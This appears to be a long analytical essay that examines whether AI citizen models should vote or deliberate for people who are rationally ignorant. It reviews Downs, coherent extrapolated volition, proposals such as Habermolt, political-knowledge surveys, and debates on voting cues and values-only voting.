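# Rational ignorance and the case for letting AI models speak for citizens

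## The argument for letting models speak for people

Rational ignorance means not learning something because the expected benefit doesn't justify the time, effort or money it would take. Economists developed the idea to explain why voters in large democracies often know little about politics. It has since become a starting point for a more radical idea. If most people will never study the questions that shape humanity's long-term future, and billions of people could not discuss them together, then perhaps an AI system should estimate what each person would think and act on the estimate. A citizen model, or digital twin, is an AI system that answers as a particular person would. Modeled participation means counting the model's answer in a decision in place of what the person says or votes.

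### Why a voter might choose not to know

The idea dates from 1957, when the economist Anthony Downs, in *Economic Theory of Political Action*, applied an ordinary rule of economics to voting: an act is worth doing if its marginal return exceeds its marginal cost. The cost of political information is mostly time, since even free facts take time to absorb. The return is the gain from voting for the better party instead of the worse one, and a voter collects that gain only if the vote decides the election. In symbols, a person studies an issue only if

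p × B > C

where p is the chance of deciding the outcome, B is what the better outcome is worth to that person, and C is the cost of study.

Suppose p is 1 in 60 million and B is $10,000. Their product is about $0.00017, or a sixtieth of a cent. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour can therefore justify about three hundredths of a second of study. To justify an hour of reading, the better outcome would have to be worth $1.2 billion to that one voter. Even this calculation overstates the value of studying, because it assumes that the reading turns a wrong vote into a right one, and often it wouldn't change the vote.

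Downs therefore described political ignorance as "a highly rational response to the facts of political life". Exceptions include people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, or need information to sway other voters or lobby the government. Everyone picks up a little from conversation and the news, but on this account most citizens would be wasting effort if they tried to learn more.

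Downs thought the result was harmful. Most people would gain from a well-informed electorate, but each would gain whether or not they informed themselves, so few do. Governments solve a similar problem with national defense by taxing everyone. Downs saw no such solution for knowledge, because people disagree about how much each citizen should know, what citizens know is hard to measure, and the intrusion would probably do people more harm than good. In a passage from his book of the same year, which DBx (2017) reprints on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, Downs writes that the voter "refuses to get enough information to discover his true views". An election then counts opinions that voters might reject if they were better informed. A citizen model is supposed to express the views they would hold with that information.

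The inequality describes only people's incentives, though. Someone who won't spend an evening on a ballot measure may be capable of understanding it, and may do so if a court or an assembly pays for the time and makes the vote count. B also includes only the voter's own gain. For a voter who cares about 300 million compatriots, each of whom stands to gain $100, B is $30 billion and p × B is $500, which is enough to justify a good deal of reading.

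### Deliberation, the long reflection and CEV

An informed public would need to deliberate as well as study privately. Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds, and it gets harder as the group grows. In a minipublic, the usual remedy, organizers pick a panel of citizens by lot, inform them about a question and give them time to deliberate. *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, a paper on technology for such panels, counts more than 1,000 of them worldwide and describes them as slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale.

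The gap between the panel and the public matters most for a civilizational question, one whose answer would bind nearly everyone for a very long time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity, once safe from extinction, should take time to work out what it wants from the future before committing to anything, a period he called the long reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay that takes up the idea, suggests that AI might make more progress in a few years than humans could in 1,000. The essay is mostly about having AI find better answers, which is different from having it find out what each living person would answer.

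Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is closer to the second service. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up farther together, to the extent that those wishes agree. Extrapolation here means estimating people's considered conclusions from what they now say, do and believe. In an example from Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone might object on reflection, but leave pizza toppings alone, since people might never agree on them. The strength and clarity of preferences matter as well as the number of people who hold them. Yudkowsky allowed that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might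 counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

### Three things a model could supply

"What a person would think" has more than one meaning, and an example from Yudkowsky helps separate them. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B.

A model of Fred's current opinion predicts "box A". Opinion polls are meant to measure current opinion too, and anyone can check the prediction by asking Fred.

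A model of what Fred would think if informed predicts "box B". Only one fact separates this from his current answer, and Fred would accept the correction at once. Checking the prediction takes slightly more work, but we can still do it by showing Fred the boxes and asking him again.

The reflective verdict is what Fred would conclude after learning the relevant facts and thinking the question through. In the diamond example, that verdict is still box B. But Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky grants that different possible futures of the same Fred would probably write different AIs. We cannot confirm a prediction of his verdict by asking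 today's Fred, and there may be no single verdict to predict.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. For example, a model that perfectly predicted everyone's current survey answers would also reproduce the ignorance that Downs described.

### The argument in numbered steps

Getting from rational ignorance to modeled participation takes several more premises. The best case for it goes like this:

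1. A decision on a civilizational question should reflect everyone's considered values.
2. Billions of people cannot inform themselves well enough to work out what their considered values imply.
3. Billions of people cannot deliberate together.
4. An AI model can estimate each person's reflective verdict, accurately and equally well for everyone.
5. So the decision should follow the model's estimates.

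Most of the argument's persuasive force comes from premises 2 and 3, but they are only about what people cannot do. Premise 4 is the only one that connects these limits to what models can do. If the best available model guessed each person's verdict from age and country and did no better than chance, people would still be short of time and a conversation among billions would still be impossible, but nobody would have a reason to use the model.

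The word "equally" in that premise matters as much as "accurately". If 60% of people would favor a rule on reflection and 40% would oppose it, a model might identify every opponent correctly but mistake one supporter in five for an opponent. It would be right about 88% of people but report only 48% support, so the rule would fail. If it instead made mistakes at the same 12% rate on both sides, it would report 57.6% support and the rule would pass. High average accuracy is therefore little evidence that the majority will win, unless the error rates are similar on both sides.

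The premises are also in tension, because the less able people are to reach reflective verdicts, the fewer real verdicts there are to test the model against. Minipublics produce something like such verdicts, but only for small groups and a limited set of questions.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. Somebody could accept them all and still prefer a minipublic, or hold that an accurate guess about a person's judgment gives no one the right to replace it. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that no other procedure would do better and that an estimate can have the authority of a decision.

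### Who comes closest to holding it

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, gave the best-known public statement of the attention problem in a talk that MIT Media Lab's *Augmented Democracy* places at the TED2018 conference. In the transcript, Amara's *A bold idea to replace politicians*, Hidalgo considers it naive to let citizens vote directly on legislation. In the 114th US Congress, the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. That is more than 80 a week over two years, on subjects most people know little about. Hidalgo called this a problem of "cognitive bandwidth" that more communication would not solve. The talk proposed giving every citizen a software agent, trained on data such as reading habits and psychological tests, that could read and vote on every bill. Owners could let the agent act on its own or have it ask before each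 decision.

Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to common questions, also cites low participation in existing schemes. Madrid let residents help decide how to spend €30 million, and only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site that put Senate bills to the public drew a few thousand votes per bill after more than a decade. People may have lacked the attention to follow the proposals, but Downs's inequality explains the low numbers equally well, since people may have seen too little return in trying.

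Hidalgo's proposal was much more limited than the full argument. The twin would predict how its owner would vote, which is a more modest aim than predicting what the owner would decide after reflection. The experiments would be unofficial and non-binding, and Hidalgo denied wanting to replace existing democracies or to hand the democratic process to a senate of twins. Hidalgo also thought the technology was not yet ready, so premise 4 was a hope for the future.

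Language models have since made such agents practical. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) starts from the limits of human attention and describes a public platform for what it calls AI-delegated deliberation. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It then joins discussions while the user is away, writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as common ground. A voting rule turns the rankings into one winning statement. Users can edit anything their agent wrote, and the platform then recalculates the result, so the scheme does not rely on prediction alone. Even so, Low and Duys accept in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that learning a person's preference is "a long way from holding a mandate". They want agents for decisions from which people are currently absent, and do not propose to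 displace anyone already taking part.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, describe a similar design and give more reasons for it. Besides saving people time, agents could discuss technical topics that people would need training to follow, and policies that depend on private information companies and governments cannot readily share. The last reason is stronger than any in Downs, because it would apply even to a citizen with unlimited time and curiosity. But Anthis and colleagues too present their agents as a way to amplify human input and caution against using them to replace it.

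CEV looks like the purest case of the argument, because it covers all of humanity and aims at reflective verdicts. Yet the motives that Yudkowsky actually listed were different:

- to defend humans, their future and what is humane in them;
- to leave room for moral growth, since present practices may one day look as bad as slavery does now;
- to spare humanity from regretting the programmers' choices forever;
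- to keep the programmers from hijacking humanity's destiny, since they deserve no larger vote than anyone else;
- to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting point;
- to keep humankind ultimately in charge of itself;
- to help people.

Yudkowsky's list of reasons for CEV includes neither the effort of becoming politically informed nor the size of a global discussion. The closest reason is that Yudkowsky thought direct voting a bad idea for now because "people's decisions are incoherent with their volitions". This objection concerns the gap between what people choose and what they would want on reflection, whatever the cause. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over once people had grown wise enough, and guessed that humanity would want CEV to provide only "emergency first aid" in the meantime. Arbital later stressed fairness to everyone and the hope that people who disagree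 about values could agree on the procedure in advance. The capacity argument for CEV is therefore a reconstruction, and an objection to it may not apply to Yudkowsky's own reasons.

Jan Leike (2023) brought the idea closer to existing technology in *Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models*. Leike started from the fact that AI systems already face questions of value, such as how to answer someone who asks about abortion, and expected them to face weightier ones, such as which drugs are safe to approve.

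Two readers each gave half of the blunt version of this argument in comments on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. One writes that the vast majority of people are "unwilling or incapable" of a productive discussion about where humanity should go. The other asks whether a safe superintelligence would be far better suited to such questions. Neither comment includes premise 4. A machine that is good at answering hard questions may not be good at predicting how each person would answer them.

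Other writers take human limits just as seriously but reject the conclusion that models should speak for people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to lower the cognitive and social barriers to discussion while people keep the choice. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries about scarce attention in online organizations that govern themselves by vote. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity*, he warned against giving power directly to AI and proposed personal agents to support voters. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) goes further, arguing that language models should be kept well clear of formal democratic decisions and used to strengthen public debate outside government.

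### A sample proposal

To test the premises, suppose the world's governments want a permanent rule for dividing the minerals, energy and territory of other planets and, eventually, other stars. They consider three options: giving every living person an equal share, giving each resource to whoever first puts it to use, or holding most of the resources in trust for people not yet born. An AI system collects records of what each adult has said and done and uses them to build a citizen model. The system then predicts which rule that adult would favor after learning the relevant facts and thinking the question through. Each prediction counts as one vote, replacing the ballot that adult would have cast, and the rule with the most votes takes effect permanently.

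The sample proposal is harsher than the schemes above. Users of Habermolt can correct their agents, and Hidalgo's experiments would bind no one. CEV would refrain from acting where people's extrapolated wishes diverged, whereas the sample proposal picks a winner even from a three-way split. The incapacity premises also look most plausible here, since few adults have a settled view on who should own an asteroid or a galaxy.

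Their verdicts might depend on philosophical theories that most of them have never encountered. *For A Deep Reflection* gives the example of two theories about the value of populations. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, so it can favor creating enormous numbers of barely happy minds. Critical-level views subtract value for each life below some threshold, so they can rank that future as worse than an empty one. Whether a person chose immediate shares or a trust for future generations could depend on which theory they came to accept, and the system would have to predict this for every adult on Earth.

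## Measuring what citizens know

The usual evidence for the second premise, that people cannot inform themselves well enough, comes from surveys that quiz them about politics. Scores have been low for as long as researchers have collected them. But the quizzes test what people can recall on the spot with nothing at stake, while the premise is about what they are able to learn. Low scores support the premise only if the quizzes measure knowledge properly and people who fail them also vote badly.

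### How the quizzes work

Measuring what citizens know requires first deciding what they ought to know. In *Measuring Political Knowledge*, Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993) reviewed textbooks, writings on citizenship and decades of polls, and asked a random sample of American political scientists which topics mattered. Of the 111 who replied, 65% considered the institutions and processes of government essential, and no other topic got a majority. Delli Carpini and Keeter accept that the choice depends on values and that no formula can settle it.

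They then put 42 questions to 610 adults by telephone. Some were open questions, where people had to produce the answer themselves, such as the names of their senators. Others offered two or three answers to choose from. Closed questions like these are quicker to ask, but people can guess. If 100 people answer a three-option question and 60 get it right, the 40 wrong answers suggest about 20 lucky guesses, so only about 40 people knew. With R right answers, W wrong ones and k options, the estimated number who knew is

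R − W / (k − 1)

This correction assumes that everyone either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which isn't true of someone who can rule out one option.

Delli Carpini and Keeter tried to prevent guessing instead. Their interviewers told people that many others don't know the answers and that they could say if they didn't know either. This method also has a drawback, because a cautious person who half-remembers an answer will pass on a question that a bolder person who remembers just as much gets right.

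"Don't know" answers are common. Delli Carpini and Keeter also analyzed the 1990–91 National Election Study, an academic survey of American voters. When asked what majority Congress needs to override a presidential veto, 37% of respondents were right, 17% were wrong or incomplete, and 46% didn't know. The figures for the length of a senator's term were 25%, 49% and 26%. A scale that counts only correct answers scores both wrong and "don't know" answers as zero, although someone who is sure of a falsehood may vote differently from someone who knows they don't know.

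From these results they built a scale of five questions:

- what job the current vice president holds (people hear the name);
- who decides whether a law is constitutional;
- what majority overrides a veto;
- which party has the most members in the House of Representatives;
- which party is more conservative.

The average respondent in 1990–91 would have got about three questions right. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) describe the scale as one that scholars often use.

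A test this short can work because people who know one kind of political fact tend to know others. To check whether the scores reflected what people knew outside the survey, Delli Carpini and Keeter had 21 people hold two-hour discussions in small groups and counted the facts they used. Scores on a four-question quiz correlated with that count at 0.51 and predicted it better than education or interest in politics did. That correlation is high enough to compare groups, but it leaves about three quarters of the variation between individuals unexplained. The scale also misses specialists, such as someone who knows the rules on Social Security benefits in detail but doesn't know which party controls the House.

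Average scores depend partly on the choice of questions. Test designers often prefer questions that between 30% and 70% of people can answer, since a question everyone gets right cannot be used to tell who knows more. In the 1989 survey, 96% of people knew how long a presidential term lasts and 12% could describe the Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. A quiz made up of questions like the one about presidential terms would make the same public look very well informed.

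### What people get right

The classic study is Delli Carpini and Keeter's 1996 book *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters*, which collected more than 2,000 questions from 50 years of surveys. *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (Delli Carpini, 2005) summarizes the results. Only four in ten of the questions could be answered by most people. On a 50-question quiz, the average American got about half right, but the best-informed 30% got more than seven in ten and the worst-informed 30% only about one in four. People also didn't necessarily know the things that mattered most. Before the 1992 presidential election, 86% of likely voters could name President Bush's dog, but only 15% knew that both main candidates supported the death penalty.

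Knowledge changed little over those decades, even though schooling expanded. Delli Carpini compared earlier answers to 14 survey questions with answers from 1989. The share answering correctly had risen by 4 to 15 points on eight questions, fallen by 5 to 10 points on three, and barely changed on the other three. Adjusted for the public's higher level of education, knowledge appeared to have declined on most of the questions.

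The newest American figures come from the annual civics survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that 65% of 1,034 adults could name all three branches of government in August 2026. *More than 1 in 3 Americans can't name all 3 branches* (Scribner, 2026) adds that 11% named two, 8% one and 16% none. Freedom of speech was the only First Amendment right that more than half of respondents could name. Only 9% named all five, and a quarter wrongly included the right to bear arms.

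In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Constitution Day Survey 2025* (2025), 70% of respondents named all three branches, up from 65% in 2024. The drop in 2026 is not statistically significant, and Annenberg used different panels of respondents in different years. An earlier jump shows how much a change in method can matter. Annenberg's *Americans' Civics Knowledge Drops on First Amendment and Branches of Government* (2022) put the share below half, and its *Many Don't Know Key Facts About U.S. Constitution, Annenberg Civics Study Finds* (2023) put it at 66% a year later. A fifth of the country is unlikely to have learned the branches of government in twelve months. Annenberg had changed how it collected the data and warned against comparing the new figure with earlier ones, as Zeiger reports in *New report highlights the need for civic education*.

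Comparisons between countries are older. Delli Carpini describes a 1994 survey on world events in which 37% of Americans missed every question, the highest share among the seven nations with summary scores. Another study from that year asked people about their own national legislature. Americans averaged fewer than three correct answers out of ten, Britons more than six out of ten, and Canadians 9.8 out of 11. The questions differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a national average of nearly 90% suggests that ordinary people can remember such facts. Americans did as well as anyone at naming their own head of state, though. Nearly all of these surveys covered wealthy democracies, which contain a small share of the people the sample proposal would bind.

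### How much of the ignorance comes from the quiz

People have little reason to try hard on a surprise quiz. In *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, Prior and Lupia tested how much this affects scores, using a representative sample of 1,220 Americans in the last weeks of the 2004 presidential campaign. Everyone got the same 14 questions, on subjects such as the candidates' tax plans, the unemployment rate and the Senate vote on Iraq. They paid a randomly chosen half of the sample $1 for each correct answer. Separately, they gave a random half 24 hours to finish, while the others had one minute per question.

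| Condition | Average correct, out of 14 | Reduction in missed answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One minute per question, no pay | 4.5 | – |
| One minute per question, $1 per correct answer | 5.0 | 5% |
| 24 hours, no pay | 5.4 | 9% |
| 24 hours, $1 per correct answer | 5.6 | 12% |

Prior and Lupia describe these effects as increases of 11% to 24% in the number of correct answers. That is accurate, but the starting score was low. People in the first group missed 9.5 questions on average, and money and time together reduced that number by about an eighth.

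Pay and extra time also helped in different ways. People who did better for a dollar, with only a minute to answer, probably knew the fact but wouldn't have bothered to recall it without the pay, while those who did better with a day to answer may have looked it up. Prior and Lupia count looking things up as a skill that ordinary quizzes miss, since voters can do it before an election too. This skill matters more for premise 2 than recall does, and it showed most clearly among the lowest scorers. The share of people with fewer than three correct answers fell from 28% to 15% when they had both time and pay. Surveys may therefore exaggerate the number of people who know almost nothing by more than they exaggerate the average person's ignorance.

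Which groups appear least informed could depend on the time limit and the payment. With one minute per question, the dollar payment raised white respondents' average score from 4.7 to 5.6 but had no significant effect on nonwhite respondents' scores, and the gap between the two groups grew from 0.8 questions to 2.3. The gap between men and women also grew. With 24 hours to answer, the differences between people with more and less interest in politics shrank.

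Encouraging people to guess has an effect of similar size. According to Prior and Lupia, an experiment by Jeffery Mondak and Belinda Creel Davis found 10% to 15% more correct answers when interviewers discouraged people from saying "don't know". An increase of that size would raise the average in the 1989 survey from 48% correct to between 53% and 55% and remove roughly a tenth of the missed answers, though some of the gain would come from lucky guesses. Prior and Lupia encouraged guessing in all four of their groups, so the gains they found are in addition to this effect.

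Another complaint is that people support their party by giving answers they don't believe, which political scientists call partisan cheerleading. A Republican may say that the economy shrank under a Democratic president just to express disapproval. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues paid people small sums for correct answers to such questions, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by more than half. It shrank further when they also paid people something for admitting that they didn't know. Cheerleading therefore accounts for much of the apparent disagreement about facts, but the public would not look well informed without it, because many of the people who stopped cheerleading turned out not to know the answer.

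People who can't remember how long a senator serves may still follow the news. Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat tested this in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?* (2024), using 11 monthly surveys with about 15,000 participants in the United States. Journalists helped choose the most important recent stories about national politics, and participants had to tell true stories from invented ones. When Angelucci and Prat compared a true story with a fake one, 47% of people confidently chose the true one, 3% confidently chose the fake, and half were unsure. This is much less alarming than a public that believes whatever it reads. But recognizing a headline is a different and easier task than explaining a policy, so we can't use this result to lower the estimates of ignorance from older surveys.

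Scores remain low after each of these corrections. Prior and Lupia's respondents missed 60% of the questions even when they had a day to answer and earned a dollar for each correct answer. But a dollar is a small incentive, and nobody taught them the material.

### Voting on cues

Even if the scores are roughly right, they matter to an election only when knowing more would change how people vote. Often people may not need to know more, because they can rely on a voting cue, a simple signal such as a party label that lets them choose without studying the issue.

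Arthur Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) is the standard example of how one fact can largely substitute for detailed knowledge. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated, competing ballot measures about insurance. Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls and found that those who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like the best-informed voters. People who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

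Samuel Popkin's *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) extends the idea to much flimsier signals. While campaigning in Texas in 1976, President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without taking off the husk. Popkin argues that Mexican-American voters could reasonably take this as a sign that Ford knew little about their lives. The example also shows the weakness of cues, because a candidate can learn how to eat a tamale without learning about these voters' lives.

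Ilya Somin, a law professor, thinks that defenders of cues underestimate how much voters must already know. His main example in *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2010) is retrospective voting, which means keeping the government when things go well and replacing it when they don't. To do this properly, voters need to know which officials control the problem and whether those officials' policies made it better or worse than it would otherwise have been. Many don't. In May 2009, when a "cap and trade" bill to limit carbon emissions was one of the main proposals in Congress, only 24% of Americans knew that it concerned the environment, and 46% thought it was about health care or Wall Street. In December 2003, almost 70% did not know that Congress had passed a prescription-drug benefit, the largest new domestic program in decades, so they could not reward or punish anyone for it.

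Given Lupia's result, a summary of Somin's position from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes too far in saying that the evidence does not support the shortcut argument. *An analysis of ANES items and their use*, a study of knowledge scales, reports that researchers disagree. Some find that cues make up for missing knowledge, and others find that people need a base of knowledge to apply them. Both findings can be true. Lupia's voters had an easy cue, because everyone in California who paid premiums could guess what insurers wanted, but a voter in 2009 who thought that cap and trade was a rule for banks would have looked to the wrong people for guidance.

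Well-informed people are more likely to hold opinions, to keep them over time and to cite evidence for them, according to Donald Kinder's summary of earlier research, quoted in Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020). In Delli Carpini and Keeter's data, people who scored higher on the five-question knowledge scale also tended to have a more stable ideology over a year, but the correlation was only 0.23.

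The philosopher Thomas Christiano doubts that the quizzes show much about voting. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), he points out that people also do badly on questions about the food they eat, the machines they use and the tax rules they live under. They manage because they can rely on mechanics, doctors and friends who know more. If a failed quiz showed that someone was unfit to vote, it would also show that they were unfit to shop. Christiano thinks we should ask whether a society is organized so that the available cues are good. Skeptics who cite Downs tend to leave this out, although Downs expected voters to rely on other people's knowledge.

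The comparison with shopping is helpful up to a point, but a person who buys a bad car soon finds out and can buy a different one next time, while a person who votes for a bad trade policy may never find out. Christiano's second argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is that democracies perform too well for their voters to be as helpless as the surveys suggest. Democracies protect human rights better than other governments do, avoid famines and rarely fight one another, and groups that gain the vote tend to see their interests advance. In the American South, literacy tests and poll taxes once kept Black citizens and many poor whites from voting. After the Voting Rights Act of 1965, according to research by Gavin Wright that Christiano cites, public money for their schools and other services recovered fairly quickly. Officials had excluded them partly on the pretext that they knew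 too little, but these voters evidently knew enough to get something from their votes.

This is good evidence against the claim that uninformed people can't use a vote to protect themselves. But parents can see whether their children's school has books, so it is weaker evidence about questions far from daily life.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro offer a different defense in *The Rational Public* (1992). Individual voters may be confused, but if their mistakes point in all directions, the mistakes cancel out and the public as a whole behaves as if it were informed. Delli Carpini gives an example that fits. In 1956 and 1960, when the parties were hard to tell apart, about 20% of Americans thought the Democrats were more liberal on federal aid to minorities, and about as many thought the Republicans were. By 1968, after the parties had diverged,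 50% to 60% named the Democrats and only about 10% named the Republicans.

Suppose 10,000 people vote between options A and B, and all of them would choose A if they understood the issue. Only 1,000 understand it, and the other 9,000 in effect toss a coin. The informed voters give A 1,000 votes and the others give it about 4,500, for a total of about 5,500. The standard deviation of that total is about 47 votes, so the expected total is more than ten standard deviations above the 5,000 votes of a tie, and A practically always wins. Even with just 100 informed voters, A would win about 84% of the time.

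Now suppose the 9,000 share a misleading impression, perhaps because B has a nicer name, and each of them has a 40% chance of choosing A. The expected vote for A is 1,000 + 3,600 = 4,600, so A almost always loses. A small bias is enough to cause this, since A's expected vote falls below half once each uninformed voter's chance of choosing it drops below 44.4%. A larger electorate doesn't help. With 10 million voters in the same proportions, the random part of the error becomes negligible, but A still gets 46%.

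The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors are not random. Caplan compared the American public's answers about the economy with those of professional economists and found that the public was consistently more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, and more pessimistic. Such errors would add up rather than cancel. To explain them, Caplan extends Downs's reasoning about gathering information to how voters think about it. If one vote almost never matters, a voter loses nothing by believing whatever feels good, which Caplan calls rational irrationality. Somin accepts this account and describes voters who overvalue evidence for what they already think and ignore the rest. Giving such voters more information would therefore help less than one might hope.

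Caplan's method uses economists' views as the benchmark for judging the public's. If economists are wrong about trade, or share a bias, the gap between their views and the public's does not measure the public's error. The method is more reliable for questions about the effects of a tariff than for questions about what a country should want from its trade.

### What a score would show about the sample proposal

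If researchers quizzed the world's adults before a vote on the three rules for space resources, asking what asteroids contain, how soon anyone could mine them and which treaties already apply, the scores would probably be very low. That would be a good reason to delay the vote, but it would not show that people couldn't learn the facts. To test whether they could, researchers would have to teach people and quiz them again, and pay them more than Prior and Lupia did.

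The usual defenses of uninformed voters don't help much here either. No party has a record on how to divide the galaxy. Governments and mining companies would surely take sides, and voters could use their endorsements as cues, but nobody has seen how earlier endorsements of this kind turned out. Retrospective voting requires results to judge and a later election in which to act on them, and a permanent rule removes the later election. The democratic successes that Christiano describes came from governments that voters could replace. Somin's preferred remedy is smaller and more local government, which lets people move away from policies they dislike and gives them a reason to compare policies, but nobody could move away from a rule that covered every star.

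A citizen model would face the same lack of evidence, since few people's records would contain anything relevant. If Kinder's summary is right, the least-informed people also have the fewest stable opinions on other subjects for the system to work from. Their ignorance was supposed to justify the model, yet their estimates would depend most on the system's default assumptions. If those assumptions slightly favored one of the three rules, they would push the estimates for all nine thousand confused voters in the same direction, whereas the voters themselves might be confused in different ways.

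## Deciding whether factual ignorance weakens a person's say over values

Someone who can't name the three branches of government may still have firm views about what people owe their grandchildren. Political quizzes don't measure such views, but the argument for modeled participation depends on them, since its first premise is that decisions should reflect everyone's considered values. Real civilizational questions involve both facts and values, and we have to separate the two because ignorance of facts matters a great deal to the factual part of a question and hardly at all to the part about values.

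### What a fact could change

A judgment about ends concerns what matters for its own sake, such as fairness between generations. A judgment about means is a prediction about what would achieve an end. A judgment about a trade-off concerns how much of one end to give up for another. It depends on both values and facts, because people need to know how much they care about each end and how much of one they would lose by pursuing the other.

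The sample proposal offers equal shares of space resources, ownership by whoever first uses them, or a trust for people not yet born. Choosing among these rules involves judgments of every kind:

| Judgment | Kind | Could a fact change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do people not yet born have as strong a claim as people alive now? | End | Hardly |
| Does someone who develops a resource deserve to own it? | End | Hardly |
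| Would a first-use rule set off a race between armed governments? | Means | Yes |
| Would trustees still honor the trust in 500 years? | Means | Yes, but nobody knows the answer |
| How much wealth is it worth giving up to keep shares equal? | Trade-off | In part |

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about ends. Those who oppose stem cell research because they think a fertilized egg is a person may agree with their opponents about all the biology. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, discusses this dispute as one in which whichever side loses must live under a policy it considers a grave wrong.

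People can also have an aim for years without seeing what it requires. In another of Christiano's examples, a society devoted to equality could fail to notice that free-wheeling talk about sex in the office intimidated women and kept them quiet. It took decades to develop the concept of sexual harassment and learn something about its effects. A civics quiz would not have exposed this ignorance, because at first nobody had the knowledge it would have tested.

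Suppose equal shares would pay everyone $1,000 a year, while a first-use rule would make some people very rich and also raise the incomes of the poorest by an unknown amount. Ana would accept the inequality if the poorest gained at least $1,500 a year. Ben would accept it only if they gained at least $3,000. If the true figure is $1,200, both should vote for equal shares. If it is $2,000, Ana should vote for the first-use rule and Ben should still vote for equal shares. An economist could help them estimate the figure, but no economic finding could show whether Ana's threshold is better than Ben's.

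### Citizens as choosers of aims

Christiano built a theory of democracy on this distinction. He argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and everyone else involved in making policy pursues those aims faithfully. Citizens also decide how much of one aim to give up for another when they conflict, as Ana and Ben did. Their choices must be definite enough to guide policy, and they may not choose aims that contradict the values behind democracy and basic liberal rights. Legislators, officials and scientists then look for ways to achieve those aims. This leaves citizens with a job they can combine with work and family.

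Jason Brennan, a philosopher who doubts that most voters are competent, criticizes Christiano's scheme in *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017). He compares its citizens to a yacht owner who names the destination and leaves the sailing to a captain. The owner can tell whether the yacht has reached Bermuda or Haiti. But suppose citizens elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles in four years. The party may have failed, or every other policy may have been worse, and citizens would need to know a lot of social science to tell which.

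Christiano has conceded part of this point to a different critic, Prijić-Samaržija, whose *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* proposes an addition to the scheme. He now agrees that citizens need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing their aims. He thinks they can get it without becoming experts, because rival parties and scientists have reasons to expose bad work. A voter who can't follow the economics may still hear that most economists have rejected a party's figures. This should catch gross failures, though Christiano accepts that citizens can't judge many of the disagreements among experts. It would help much less under the sample proposal, because exposing a failure is of little use when nobody can repeal the rule.

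Brennan's objection about trade-offs is more damaging. Parties campaign on trade-offs rather than pure values. A party might offer more environmental protection in exchange for slower economic growth, and voters can't sensibly choose between those aims without knowing how much growth they would lose. In principle, voters could choose conditionally, as Ana did when she set a threshold without knowing the true figure, but people may not have a threshold until they see what is at stake.

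*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of planning for end-of-life care, offers a little evidence on this. Fifteen people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them by stating their preferences and then working through five rounds of concrete scenarios. Nine of them revised at least one preference. After the fourth scenario, one participant lowered the settings for both pain and cost from 5 to 1, explaining that resuscitation would be burdensome. The sample is tiny, and some participants changed their settings to steer the agent rather than because their views had shifted. Still, Brennan seems right that people may not stand by trade-offs they state in the abstract, though this study addressed the problem just by showing them some cases.

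### Whether voters also need philosophy

Somin argues that theories of deliberative democracy also require citizens to understand moral and philosophical arguments, in addition to facts. Someone debating free trade would need to know something about its economic effects and judge which arguments are legitimate. Under one influential theory, arguments must treat all citizens as equals and may not rely on certain religious claims. Somin points out that even some experts struggle to distinguish religious arguments from secular ones.

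Much of this burden comes from the theory Somin is attacking, which restricts the reasons citizens may argue from. Christiano rejects these restrictions and would let citizens use whatever reasons they believe are correct, so they wouldn't have to learn the rules. Part of the burden remains under any theory, because people can contradict themselves or miss what their own principles imply, and Somin cites research showing that they often make basic logical errors. He also acknowledges that there is much less data on the public's moral reasoning than on its factual knowledge, and that ignorance may be less extreme in moral reasoning.

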